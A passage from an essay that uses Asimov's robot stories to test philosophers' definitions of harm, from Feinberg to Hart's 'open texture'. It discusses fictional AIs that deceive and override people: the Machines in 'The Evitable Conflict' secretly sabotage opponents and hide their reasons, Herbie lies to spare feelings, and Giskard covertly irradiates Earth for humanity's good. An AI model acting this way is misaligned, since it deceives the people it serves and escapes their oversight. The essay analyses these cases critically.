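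Surgery requires a similar comparison over a longer period, since the surgeon cuts now to prevent something worse later. Clarke mentions keeping robots out of operating theatres as the practical way to avoid such decisions, though "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) has a robot surgeon. In other stories the comparison is harder because the harms are of different kinds or affect different people.

### A death that doesn't last

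In "Escape!" (1945), a rival company, Consolidated Robots, wants U.S. Robots' giant computer, the Brain, to design an engine for interstellar travel. Consolidated's own computer has broken down, apparently over the same problem. Lanning thinks this happened because a robot could never supply a solution that involved killing or injuring people, but might also be unable to refuse if somebody demanded an answer urgently enough. Managers at U.S. Robots suspect that Consolidated hopes to wreck the Brain as well.

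Calvin plans to find the dangerous part of the problem by feeding the Brain the data one sheet at a time. The Brain has the personality of a child, so it takes life less seriously than Consolidated's machine did and is slower to recognise a dilemma. She therefore expects it to reject the dangerous sheet before the conflict can damage it. To keep it calm, she tells it that a sheet may involve damage to people or even death, but that "we don't mind", and that it should hand the sheet back.

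The Brain doesn't hand anything back and says it can build the ship. It has robots build it in about two months, then sends Powell and Donovan off in it without warning. They find no controls or engines. They can hear radio messages but can't reply, and the only food is beans and milk. During the interstellar jump they seem to die. Powell hears an advertisement for coffins and a crowd queuing to enter hell, while Donovan hears a sermon about hellfire. They wake up outside the galaxy, and the Brain later brings them home.

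Calvin explains that the equation for the jump included an interval in which the crew would be dead. Consolidated's machine broke down at that point. Her remark had made death seem less important to the Brain, though not unimportant, which gave it time to look at the equation again and see that the crew would come back to life. The harm was therefore smaller than it had first seemed, but it still unbalanced the Brain slightly. The Brain developed a sense of humour, which Calvin calls a partial escape from reality, and played practical jokes on the crew.

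Calvin had not intended any of this, since she did mind about death and had wanted the Brain to give the sheet back. Her order fell under the Second Law and could not have overridden the First, but by playing down death she weakened the First Law's effect on the Brain. Ninheimer silenced Easy in a similar way, by describing a harm. Anyone a robot believes could presumably influence it in these ways with worse intentions. Calvin insists that the First Law can never be broken, and the Brain would probably have refused to cause a permanent death, but Asimov doesn't test this because the death in the story is temporary.

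The Brain also seems to have given the crew's fear very little weight. It kept them warm and fed, but they spent days wondering whether they would ever get back, and then they experienced dying. Herbie would have counted this distress as harm. When Calvin asks whether the jump will hurt them, the Brain falls silent and then asks whether it has to answer, so it apparently knows the subject is sensitive. Donovan is outraged when Calvin says the Brain "meant no harm", but he soon suggests letting it have a little more fun if Consolidated tests the ship, and Lanning gravely agrees that this would be just and proper.

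### Small harms to protect humanity

In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), robots weigh harms to different people. By 2052, computers called the Machines direct the world's economy, one in each of its four Regions, and small things have started to go wrong. World Steel has produced twenty thousand tons too much, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a mercury mine in Spain is short of its target. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, thinks that members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines, are trying to discredit them by ignoring their instructions. He wants to outlaw the society.

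Calvin says that the Machines are causing the trouble themselves. A Machine that knows an executive tends to disobey can adjust its instructions so that his disobedience produces the result it wants. She believes that the Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole. Economic disruption would harm humanity most, and destroying the Machines would be the most likely cause of serious disruption. The Machines therefore arrange small failures that remove their opponents from their positions. Vrasayana loses his factory but finds another job, and the engineer Villafranca loses control of the canal project. According to Calvin, a Machine can't harm a person "more than minimally, and that only to save a greater number".

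Calvin's account of the harm is incomplete. A food plant at Tientsin has closed several vats, temporarily laid off workers and sent some of them to Ceylon. If this is part of the Machines' plan, the plan harms those workers too, though Calvin mentions only the society's members. She also doesn't estimate how likely the society was to destroy the Machines. A small harm to a few people is easy to justify if it prevents a worldwide collapse, but harder to justify if the collapse was never likely.

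Calvin's rule depends partly on counting people, as do some other stories Clarke discusses. In one, the justification is that judging people's talent, intelligence or usefulness to society would take so long that a robot could hardly act, "so we go by numbers". Counting works when everybody faces the same harm, as when a robot can rescue either two people from a fire or five, but it doesn't establish whether ruining one man's career is worse than slightly inconveniencing a million people. People don't always count equally in the stories, either. Clarke quotes a robot that tells a person it must put their safety ahead of anyone else's.

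The Machines apparently count hurt feelings as harm too. When Byerley asked one of them why its decision about steel had gone wrong, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin points out that there could still be an explanation, and she thinks the Machine withheld it because learning that the Machines were directing their future would make people unhappy and hurt their pride. Herbie refused to give Lanning and Bogert his solution for a similar reason, but they knew he had it. The Machines can hide what they know more easily because hardly anyone suspects them of hiding anything.

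Clarke interprets the errors as "artificial stupidity", which encourages people to think that the Machines are fallible and that humans still have a role. That fits the secrecy, but Calvin thinks the errors are there to remove opponents. A general belief that the Machines were failing would be dangerous, since people might stop using them. Calvin is rather careless with a secret that she thinks could hurt humanity. She tells Byerley, and five years later a journalist whose agency has a potential audience of three billion.

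No human can check how the Machines weigh one harm against another. The company's director of research says that engineers used one brain to help calculate a more complicated one, and that the Machines are the result of ten such steps. Calvin admits that people don't know what would be best for humanity. She says it might be a farming society with fewer people, a rigid caste system, or anarchy, and that the Machines will take everyone there, preferably without telling them. She trusts the Machines because they follow the First Law. But the law can justify that trust only if the Machines have the right idea of what harms people, and by her own account people wouldn't know whether they do. Byerley finds the prospect horrible, while Calvin suggests that it may be wonderful.

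### Harms a robot doesn't know about

A robot can weigh only the harms it knows about. In the novel *The Naked Sun* (1957), Elijah Baley, the detective from "Mirror Image", argues that the usual wording of the First Law is misleading for this reason. In his version, a robot may do nothing that "to its knowledge" will harm a human being, and may not knowingly allow one to come to harm. A robot could therefore obey the law and still help a murderer who ordered it to add something to a person's food without mentioning that it was poison. The murderer could also have one robot prepare a drink and another, unaware of the ingredients, serve it.

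Weighing harms better would not have helped the victim, because neither robot knew it was helping to poison anyone. Calvin changed the Brain's behaviour by playing down a harm it was going to find, while the murderer in Baley's case changed the robots' behaviour by hiding the harm from them.

The word "knowledge" also doesn't specify how sure a robot must be. If it means certainty, a robot could serve a drink that it thought was probably poisoned. If any suspicion is enough, it could never serve a drink. The robots at Hyper Base, who worried that a man might forget the time, were close to applying this second standard. A common solution is to multiply the size of a harm by its probability, so that a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 50 counts the same as a certain harm of 5. But Clarke points out that most of these probabilities are estimates that depend on the judgement of a person or a robot.

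Making a careful estimate also takes time. Clarke asks whether a robot that sees someone in danger should act at once or stop to gather more information, which might reveal a better plan or somebody in greater danger. A robot that always stopped to check would often act too late, and Robbie had only half a second to act.

### The rules in *The Robots of Dawn*

By the time of *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), robots have rules for close decisions. Clarke quotes three:

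1. Harm that a robot does by acting generally outweighs harm that it allows by not acting, if other things are reasonably equal.
2. If the truth and a falsehood would do roughly equal harm, the robot generally chooses the truth.
3. If the robot judges two options to be exactly equal in the misery they produce, it picks one unpredictably and follows it without question.

These rules can be applied to Herbie's final dilemma, in which he would hurt Lanning and Bogert by either giving them the solution or withholding it. The story has no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that giving the solution would hurt Lanning's pride by 20 points and Bogert's by 30, a total of 50, and that withholding it would frustrate each man by 30 points, a total of 60. Giving the solution is an action and withholding it is not, so the first rule adds weight to the harm from giving it. The rule doesn't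 specify how much weight to add, so the table shows several possibilities.

| Invented weighting | Harm of giving the solution | Harm of withholding it | What Herbie does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by action counts the same as harm by inaction | 50 | 60 | Gives it |
| Harm by action counts 1.2 times as much | 60 | 60 | Picks at random |
| Harm by action counts 1.5 times as much | 75 | 60 | Withholds it |
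| The same, but hurt pride counts only half | 37.5 | 60 | Gives it |

Herbie survives in every row, and the third rule would have protected him even in an exact tie. Calvin destroyed him by repeating the two sides of his dilemma until he collapsed, which she could hardly have done to a robot that had picked one side and refused to reconsider. But Herbie's decision changes three times as the weights change, even though the two men's feelings are the same in every row.

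The second rule applies to Bogert's earlier question about whether Lanning had resigned. Suppose the truth would disappoint Bogert, causing 20 points of harm, while a lie would cause none at first and 30 if he found out. Both answers are actions, so the first rule doesn't favour either. If Bogert is certain to find out, the lie causes 30 points of harm and Herbie tells the truth. If the chance that he finds out is two in three, the lie causes 20 on average, the same as the truth, and the second rule again favours the truth. If the chance is one in two, the lie causes only 15 on average, and Herbie's answer depends on whether 15 and 20 are "roughly equal". If Herbie counts only how Bogert feels at the time, as he seems to in the story, the lie causes no harm and he tells it.

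Any set of figures would prevent the breakdown, even an absurd one. A robot that put Bogert's disappointment at 5,000 points would have no trouble deciding, and it would hardly ever give him bad news. The rules help a robot decide once it has figures, but somebody has to supply those figures, and philosophers disagree about how to measure whether a person is worse off.

The First Law also does not mention benefits. The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) must guard people from harm. They protect people from stress, unhappiness and anything risky, until people have nothing left to do but sit still. An Asimov robot that weighed only harms might behave similarly. It would have good reason to stop a climber from leaving home unless it counted boredom or lost freedom as harm.

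Weighing harms doesn't prevent every breakdown in *The Robots of Dawn*. The plot concerns a robot that has apparently suffered a mental freeze-out, and according to a passage Clarke quotes, there is always some way to set up a contradiction, however intricate the brain. Clarke thinks a robot should be able to recognise a deadlock and either choose arbitrarily or make a small change, such as moving a short distance, before reassessing. A short move would not have freed Speedy in "Runaround", because the Second and Third Laws would have pushed him back to his circle. He would have had to choose between going on and giving up, and then stick to his choice.

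### Harm to humanity

In *The Caves of Steel* (1954), Baley makes the case against weighing harms with a cynical version of the First Law, in which a robot must not hurt a human being unless it can find a way to prove that this is for that person's ultimate good. In Jacques Brécard's 1956 French translation, the robot must instead prove that the harm would benefit humanity in general. With that change, all the benefit may go to people other than the one who is hurt.

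In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Daneel and the mind-reading robot Giskard reach a position close to Brécard's. Under a strict First Law, a robot would have to protect one person even if that put the survival of the human race at risk. The two robots therefore come to accept a higher law, the Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. The First Law then applies only where it doesn't conflict with the Zeroth. Calvin had already guessed in "The Evitable Conflict" that the Machines followed much the same principle.

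A human roboticist in the novel objects that humanity is an abstraction. A robot can point to an injured person and see the injury, but it can do neither with humanity. One of the robots later replies that it can detect the hum of mental activity from Earth's whole population, and it imagines a similar hum from the whole galaxy. Clarke suspects that robots that learn to reason about such abstractions will also become good at sophistry. Even if the hum is real, it shows only that people are there and thinking, not whether they would be better off living somewhere else, which is what Giskard has to decide.

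One of the robots also objects that the First Law deals with specific individuals and certainties, while the new law deals with "vague groups and probabilities". Clarke replies that harm to individuals involves probabilities too, as it did at Hyper Base, but he agrees that these probabilities are much harder to estimate for groups.

Giskard applies the new law at the end of the novel. He allows a plan to go ahead that will slowly make Earth radioactive, because he expects this to drive its people out to settle the galaxy. He can't be sure that this will benefit humanity, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. The tie-breaking rule from *The Robots of Dawn* doesn't help him, because it applies to a robot that judges two harms to be equal, and Giskard can't tell how large the harms are.

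In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set thousands of years later, Golan Trevize asks Daneel how he decides what is injurious to humanity as a whole. Daneel admits that the Zeroth Law was the answer only in theory, and that "in practice, we could never decide". He says that injury to a person can be estimated and judged because a human being is a concrete object, while humanity is an abstraction. He probably overestimates how easily harm to individuals can be judged. In "Mirror Image", Daneel had brought Baley a dispute between two mathematicians, and neither mathematician's robot could give a general rule for deciding which man's disgrace would be worse.

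## Philosophers' definitions of harm, tested on the stories

If injury to one person is as easy to judge as Daneel supposes, it should be possible to define. Nobody at U.S. Robots tries, but philosophers have tried to define harm for decades, usually for another purpose, such as deciding what the criminal law may forbid. Several of their definitions are exact enough to apply to Asimov's plots, and they lead to different conclusions about Herbie.

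### Hurt, harm and Calvin's disappointment

The most influential definition comes from *Harm to Others* (1984), by the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. He was examining the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill stated in *On Liberty* (1859) and which lets society use force against people only to prevent harm to others. Like a robot-maker, a government that follows this principle has to limit what counts as harm. If every unpleasant feeling counted, the government could forbid almost anything.

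Feinberg therefore separated harm from hurt. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others* (2023) quotes a passage in which he divides unhappy but not necessarily harmful experiences into those that hurt and those that offend. The second group contains mental states that aren't painful but everybody dislikes, including frustration, embarrassment and shame.

Harm in the broad sense is a setback to interests. A person has an interest in something if they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Feinberg's earlier essay *Harm and Self-Interest* distinguishes welfare interests, such as health and enough money to live on, from ulterior interests, such as raising a family or producing a book. Wanting something badly is not enough to create an interest. Most football fans who haven't bet on a match have no interest in its result in this sense, however much they want their team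 to win. An ulterior interest requires a stable, deep-rooted want for something the person can reasonably hope for and help bring about. Feinberg also warns against confusing disappointment at a real loss with a "loss" that consists only of disappointment.

Before Herbie spoke, Calvin thought Ashe was out of reach and did nothing to attract him. Her love was deep-rooted, but her hope of winning him was close to an idle wish. By Feinberg's definition, the truth would probably have hurt her without harming her, and the First Law would have allowed Herbie to tell it. Instead, Herbie lied that Ashe loved her. Because Herbie could read minds, she now had good evidence for hoping, and she started wearing make-up. By the time Ashe mentioned his wedding, she had something like an ulterior interest to lose. Herbie may therefore have created the interest that the truth set back. Whether he did depends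 on what "reasonably" means, since her hope was reasonable on her evidence but not on the facts.

Misery can also set back other interests, for example by ruining someone's health or leaving them unable to work. Feinberg counts some suffering as harm, not mere hurt. He takes it as obvious that anyone who drives a person to despair by disappointing them also harms that person's loving spouse.

Bogert's case is simpler. He had an interest in becoming director. The news that Lanning was staying would not have set that interest back, because Lanning was staying whether Bogert knew it or not. The lie did set it back, because it led him to defy his superior and risk suspension. The embarrassment and frustration that trap Herbie in the final scene are both on Feinberg's list. Unless Lanning and Bogert would lose their standing in the company by being outdone, Herbie harms them neither by speaking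 nor by staying silent, so he is free to do either.

Feinberg's definition covers more than bodily injury, but it doesn't include every hurt feeling. By this standard, Easy was right to treat the end of Ninheimer's career as harm, and Herbie was mostly wrong to treat hurt pride as harm.

Feinberg recognised a second sense of harming, in which harming people means wronging them. *Harm* (Andrew Jason Cohen, 2018) explains that he required both senses for the harm principle, so only a wrongful setback to interests counts. This extra condition would be useful to a robot. Ashe's marriage may set back Calvin's interests, but he does not wrong her by marrying somebody else. Without the condition, the inaction clause would give Herbie a reason to stop the wedding.

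With this condition, however, the clause would lose much of its point. The Mercury sunlight in "Runaround" doesn't wrong Powell, so Speedy could let him die in the heat. Feinberg himself notes that a plague or an earthquake can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense, though not in the usual legal one. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, objects to the condition more generally. He argues that somebody who damages another person's interests has harmed them, even if nobody was at fault. Fault matters to whether the law should hold someone liable. Perry's view suits the First Law better, since the First Law is meant to protect people and a robot that assigns blame first may act too late to protect them.

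### A formula and its comparisons

To measure a setback, one needs a starting point. The comparative account of harm takes this to be how things would otherwise have gone. Nathan Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives a formal version, which comes in simpler notation to this:

*Event e harms person S if and only if W(S, with e) < W(S, without e).*

Here W is S's overall welfare, and the size of the harm is the difference between the two values. "Without e" refers to the closest possible world in which e doesn't happen, the one that otherwise differs least from the actual world.

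Suppose each week of Calvin's life has a score from 0 to 10 for how she feels. The table stretches the plot of "Liar!" over four weeks to make the arithmetic easy, with Ashe announcing his engagement at the start of the third week. All the figures are invented.

| What Herbie does | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Says nothing | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
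| Lies | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 15 |

The lie leaves Calvin one point worse off than the truth would have, which makes it a harm, but one point better off than silence would have, which makes it a benefit. The right comparison under the formula is with whatever would have happened if Herbie hadn't told that lie, which is hard to determine from the story. Calvin had ordered him to keep quiet, which suggests he would have stayed silent. But the First Law had already overridden her order, and Herbie believed that the truth would hurt, so he might well have told her a different comforting lie. If that lie would have left her with the same score, the one he told did her no harm.

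The verdict also depends on the period counted. After two weeks the lie totals 14 points, silence 8 and the truth 6, so a robot that looks only that far ahead will lie.

So far the scores measure only feelings. Someone persuaded by the experience machine argument might think that being deceived about love makes a life go worse even while it feels good. If each of Calvin's two deluded weeks loses 3 points, the lie's total drops to 9, and it then harms her by either comparison. On another view, welfare is getting what you want. Calvin wants Ashe to love her, and he doesn't in any row, so the lie didn't affect whether she got that. It could harm her only by thwarting other wants, such as the wish not to make a fool of herself.

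Philosophers generally consider this flexibility an advantage. In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh lists compatibility with different theories of welfare as one feature of a good definition. But an engineer given a definition that leaves the theory open would still not know which figures to put into the robot.

Under this formula, even an absolute ban on harm would permit successful surgery and Robbie's rescue of Gloria. She was far better off winded than run over, so on the whole he did her no harm. But this reasoning applies only when the same person gains and loses, so it wouldn't help a robot that has to choose between Lanning and Bogert.

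The comparative account also has the unwelcome consequence that the ordinary First Law already contains the exception in Baley's cynical version, because hurting people for their ultimate good doesn't harm them if it succeeds. Tony's staged romance with Claire would count as harmless as long as she ended up better off.

### Two weights and a set of golf clubs

Suppose two of the modified Nestors each drop a weight on the same man at the same moment, and either weight alone would kill him. If either robot had done nothing, the other's weight would still have killed him. By the formula, neither robot harmed him, so a law that forbids only harming people permits both acts. Perry cites a 1927 Wisconsin case with the same structure, in which two fires joined and burned down a house that either alone could have destroyed.

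The philosopher Neil Feit has proposed that such events harm the victim together even if neither does so alone. That is a sensible description of the man's death, but it wouldn't help U.S. Robots, because the First Law binds each robot separately and neither robot dropped both weights.

Feinberg considered a related case in a later article. A taxi driver's negligence breaks a passenger's leg, so the passenger misses a flight that crashes and kills everyone aboard. Most people would say that the driver harmed the passenger, though he would have died without the accident. Feinberg replied that the passenger was worse off between the accident and the crash, and that this was enough. Perry thinks this reply fails because the formula compares everything that would have happened, so there is no good reason to end the comparison before the crash. A defender of the formula can instead say that the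 accident harmed the passenger in one respect and benefited him overall. Hanna's formula allows this because it covers only overall harm. This defense works less well for the man under the two weights, who is no worse off in any respect than he would have been.

Perry prefers to compare the victim with his own past. The passenger's leg was uninjured before the accident, and the man was alive before the weights fell, so in both cases somebody made the victim worse off than he was before. *What it means for an event to harm* (2024) defends a similar view, that harming people means causing them to be worse off relative to their own history.

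Feinberg rejected the historical test with the example of a model who is wrongfully detained on the day of a beauty contest in which she would have won a million dollars. The detention leaves her no poorer than she was the day before, yet it seems to harm her. He also imagined a doctor who improves a patient's condition, but negligently improves it less than she should have. A robot surgeon could do the same, and under the historical test this would not be harm.

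The comparative formula handles the model easily, but it goes wrong when someone merely fails to help. In a standard example, Batman doesn't give Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but Batman hasn't harmed him. If failing to act counts as an event, then a Nestor that stands by while a technician faints in a gamma field leaves him worse off than if it had helped, and so harms him. The weakened First Law would then forbid everything that the missing inaction clause had forbidden, and U.S. Robots would have achieved nothing by shortening it. Robots would also have to give people gifts such as golf clubs, because withholding them would count as harm.

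A defender might exclude failures to act, but would then have to distinguish them from actions, which was the difficulty with the falling weight. A defender could also change the baseline. Cohen describes Sue, who is drowning in a lake while somebody in a boat turns away. Her interests had suffered a setback before the boat arrived, so on one view the boater does not harm her. Other views measure harm from what is normal for people. Sue would normally be on dry land, so abandoning her counts as harm, but Robin can be normal without golf clubs, so his lack of them does not. That gives the right answers here, but the engineers would have to decide what is normal, and at Hyper Base people stood in gamma rays as part of their job.

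Computer scientists have also defined harm using causal models, which use equations to represent how some things depend on others. But a person still has to choose the default outcome to compare with the actual one.

### Harm as a bad state

Since many of these difficulties come from the comparison, some philosophers drop it. On the non-comparative account, harming someone means causing them to be in a bad state, whatever state they would otherwise have been in. In a 1999 article, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagined a rich man who flies over a neighbouring island, dropping cubes of gold worth five million dollars each for islanders who are already comfortable. One cube breaks a man's arm, and he keeps the gold. He may be better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the donor has still harmed him, and that an unrequested windfall doesn't justify breaking his arm. Her own definition emphasises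 conditions in which a person's experience or circumstances conflict with their will.

The American philosopher Elizabeth Harman defines harm by a list of bad states instead. *In Defense of Non-Comparative Harm* quotes her list as "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability, or death". Both Nestors in the two-weight case help to cause a death, so both harm the man. Robin isn't in a bad state merely because he has no new golf clubs, so Batman doesn't harm him.

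Herbie faces his dilemma again, however, because "mental discomfort" describes fairly well what Lanning and Bogert would feel. If failing to relieve discomfort also counts as harm, he has no harmless option. Harman allows that benefits can sometimes justify causing harm. The First Law makes no such allowance, so applying her fairly ordinary list under it could destroy a robot.

In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, Harman (2004) tries to solve the non-identity problem, which concerns actions that affect who will exist. She explains that some of these actions seem wrong because they harm future people, though those people would never have existed otherwise and so are not worse off. Giskard's decision at the end of *Robots and Empire* is such an action. As Earth slowly becomes radioactive, its people move away, meet different partners and have different children. After enough generations,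 probably everyone alive owes their existence to his plan. Suppose one of them, still on Earth, becomes ill from the radiation but has a life worth living. On the comparative account, Giskard hasn't harmed her, because she wouldn't have been born without him, but on Harman's account he has, because disease is a bad state and he helped to cause it.

A plan like Giskard's makes these people ill, but it also gives them their lives. Harman argues in *Harming as Causing Harm* that such benefits can't justify the harm, because somebody else would typically have received similar benefits if the action hadn't been taken. Giskard might dispute that others would have benefited similarly, since he believed that humanity would do worse if it stayed on Earth.

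The non-comparative account also has problem cases. Suppose a blow to the head leaves Humboldt, one of the galaxy's three greatest mathematicians, with average mathematical ability. Average ability isn't a bad state, so on this account the blow hasn't harmed him, though it obviously has. A drug that reduces agony to a mild ache leaves the patient in discomfort, and a defender of the account must explain why the drug hasn't harmed her. Robbie's rescue also becomes a harm again, because being winded is painful. Gardner (2014) considers the account inadequate but thinks another view of harm might still solve the non-identity problem.

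Unruh suggests combining two accounts, so that people suffer harm if they become worse off than before or if they are badly off. This covers Humboldt and the sick woman on Earth, but it doesn't obviously cover the million dollars that Feinberg's model failed to win.

Under both the comparative and the non-comparative account, a Nestor that releases a weight harms someone if the weight hits him. If the robot catches the weight, the person is neither worse off nor in a bad state, so the release was harmless. Whether the release counts as harm is therefore not settled until the robot decides whether to catch the weight. A law for robots would have to forbid creating the risk, but neither account includes risk in its definition of harm.

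### Whether to give up the word

In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley responded to difficulties like these by recommending that moral theorists replace the concept of harm with "more well-behaved" ones. He set out seven requirements for a definition, including that it classify clear cases correctly, fit any theory of welfare, and identify something that all harms have in common. He argued that no existing account met reasonable requirements, and he called the attempts a mess. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, finds five of the seven requirements unobjectionable.

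U.S. Robots could take this advice by replacing "harm" in the First Law with a comparison. The law might require a robot to leave people at least as well off as they would be if it had switched itself off. Herbie could then either tell Calvin the truth or lie to her, since both leave her better off than silence would, according to the table's original figures. The rule would be clearer than the First Law, but it would also let a robot watch someone drown, because a switched-off robot wouldn't have saved them either.

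Alastair Norcross, an American philosopher, keeps the word "harm" but denies that there is always one correct comparison. *Harming In Context* (Norcross 2005) argues that whether an act harms someone depends on which alternative the conversation makes relevant. It is correct to say that Herbie's lie harmed Calvin when the question is why he didn't tell the truth, and that it did her a little good when the question is why he didn't keep quiet as she asked. People manage this well because they usually know what the conversation is about. A robot deciding what to do may have no conversation to go by, and if it has one, the person talking to it can change what counts as harm by bringing up a different alternative.

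Defenders of the comparative account accept some of this. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) agrees that the comparisons depend on context, as statements about what would have happened often do, but argues that the account can still answer its critics. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the usual version against Norcross and concludes that moral theorists can go on classifying some acts as harmful without naming an alternative each time. Norcross's 2025 reply, *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, argues that Eggleston's version has some of the same problems. Norcross also suggests that his own view is close to that of Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who prefers to make the contrast explicit. That would mean saying that Herbie harmed Calvin by lying rather than telling the truth. A robot could calculate harm in this sense if someone told it which contrasts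 mattered.

The dispute over second causes and failures to help hasn't ended either. De Villiers Botha argues that Hanna's defence fails on both points, but doesn't necessarily agree with Bradley that the concept should be abandoned. *A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that the comparative account and its main causal rival are probably both false, and proposes that to harm someone is to have a negative influence on their well-being. This definition avoids some of the counterexamples, but an engineer would still have to work out what counts as an influence.

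Cohen gives the most practical answer to the sceptics. He proposes starting from indisputable cases of harm, such as a stabbing, and reasoning by analogy to the doubtful ones, as judges do. He welcomes the remaining vagueness because people must then do the moral thinking before they interfere with anybody. This is a good reply to the complaint that "harm" has no sharp boundary, but a weaker one to Bradley, who complains that the definitions go wrong even in clear cases, such as a killing with two sufficient causes.

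Cohen's method also requires someone to draw the analogies. In court, a judge can hear both sides and take months to decide. When a technician stepped into the gamma field at Hyper Base, the nearest robot had to decide immediately whether he was more like a man at work or a man in a fire.

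## Whether the First Law says anything until harm is defined

The robots at Hyper Base knew which danger they had to judge, but the AI system imagined in Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) has much less to go on. A chief executive tells it to maximise profits without harming anyone. It asks what harm means, and whether it may drive hard bargains, sell people things they don't need, or lobby the government. It adds that being generous to everyone would harm the stockholders, because the company would fail and they would lose their money. The order leaves all the difficult decisions unmade, though it sounded clear.

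The same complaint applies to the First Law. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What the First Law requires in a particular case depends on what counts as harm.
2. Nobody can settle what counts as harm without moral judgement.
3. The Three Laws don't supply that judgement.
4. So a robot that applies the First Law well must get its ethics from somewhere else.

On this view, the First Law gives no verdicts until someone defines harm, and different definitions give different verdicts.

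The First Law has some content even if no one has defined "harm". It puts avoiding harm above obeying orders and above the robot's own survival, and its inaction clause makes a robot responsible for harm that it could prevent. U.S. Robots changed its robots' behaviour a great deal by deleting that clause, without changing the meaning of "harm". The argument is about whether the law has enough content to decide cases.

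### Three meanings of "undefinable"

People who call harm undefinable may mean that nobody has found a definition everyone accepts, that every accurate definition contains other moral words, such as "wrongful" or "worse off", or that no definition is precise enough for a machine to check. A definition can fail in one of these ways and succeed in another, as three candidates show.

| Harm is whatever ... | Do people agree on it? | Is it free of moral words? | Can a machine check it? |
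|---|---|---|---|
| leaves a person worse off than they would have been | No | No, because "worse off" depends on what makes a life go well | Only by estimating how the person's life would have gone |
| presses on a person's body harder than a fixed limit | No, because it omits too much | Yes | Yes, with a sensor |
| most of a panel of ten people call harm | No | Yes | Yes, by counting votes |

Lack of agreement is the least serious of these problems. Philosophers' definitions of harm have all met counterexamples, but people use the word "game" well without an agreed definition, and a robot might do the same with "harm". The argument that the First Law is empty until harm is defined depends mainly on the moral words in the definitions, such as "worse off". If harm means being worse off, a robot can't apply the definition until someone has decided whether a comforting illusion makes Calvin's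 life better or worse.

The panel shows the risk of relying too much on the wording. Its definition contains no moral terms and a simple program could apply it, but the ten people on the panel still have to make moral judgements when they vote.

### Clear cases and vehicles in the park

Many cases can be judged without a definition of harm. Two engineers who disagreed about whether hurt feelings count as harm would still have agreed that Powell was coming to harm on Mercury.

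The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this point about rules in general in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). He imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic alone can't settle whether the word applies in the penumbra, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding.

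Hart called this feature of rules "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He took the term from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. According to Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture*, Waismann argued that language is necessarily open-textured.

Hart thought better drafting could reduce this uncertainty but never remove it. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of circumstances, and they haven't decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it arises. Somebody who bans cars from a park for the sake of peace and quiet hasn't yet decided whether quiet also matters more than letting a child drive an electric toy car there.

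U.S. Robots was in that position before Herbie. It had decided that people's lives mattered more than a robot's orders, but it had never had to choose between an employee's feelings and the truth. Bogert hadn't considered such cases when he said "any kind" of harm, although his answer sounded like a decision about them.

The First Law therefore has a core of clear cases despite its open texture, which limits what the argument can prove. A robot needs ethics from elsewhere for the doubtful cases, and perhaps only for those. The core can be large for some subjects. Hart explained that a fixed rule against killing works well because very few considerations outweigh protecting life, and the exceptions, such as self-defence, are fairly simple to list. A First Law that forbade only killing would seldom need interpretation.

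"Harm" is a harder word than "vehicle", however, even in cases that look clear. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied to Hart with an example that Schauer discusses in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose.

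In ordinary English, a surgeon's deep cut in the abdomen is an injury, so a robot that applied the First Law by ordinary meaning alone would take the scalpel away. To see why it shouldn't, the robot has to know that the law exists to protect people and that the operation does too. The cut is more a central case of "injury" than a borderline one, but following the word's ordinary meaning here gives the wrong result.

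Schauer also explains that Hart wanted to show that officials can identify and apply some laws without making moral judgements, so he needed a rule whose main terms seemed morally neutral, as "vehicle" does. "Harm", however, is on many views a thick term, meaning that it both describes and evaluates. Someone who says that a drug harmed a patient reports an effect and also judges it to be bad for the patient.

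Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can separate the two parts. In 1981 John McDowell suggested that an outsider who didn't understand the point of such an evaluation couldn't predict how people would apply the word to new cases, because the cases might have nothing else in common. If that is true of harm, a robot could memorise thousands of burns, fractures and ruined careers and still not be able to tell whether Herbie's lies are harmful. Sceptics reply that the cases may follow a pattern that a neutral description could capture, even if a very long one. A machine that learned from examples might then pick up the pattern without anyone writing it down.

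A robot's makers would have to choose whose usage of "harm" it should follow. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) found that a rule's moral purpose affected how participants read it when conditions favoured a spontaneous judgement, but that they kept more closely to the text when conditions favoured analysis. Ordinary readers thus interpret rules in both of the ways that Hart and Fuller described, so instructing a robot to read the First Law "as people would" doesn't settle whether it should follow the law's text or its purpose.

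### A definition in newtons

Designers of real robots have gone ahead without a definition of harm that philosophers agree on. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes safety standards for industrial robots. Its technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), covers collaborative robots, which work beside people without a fence.

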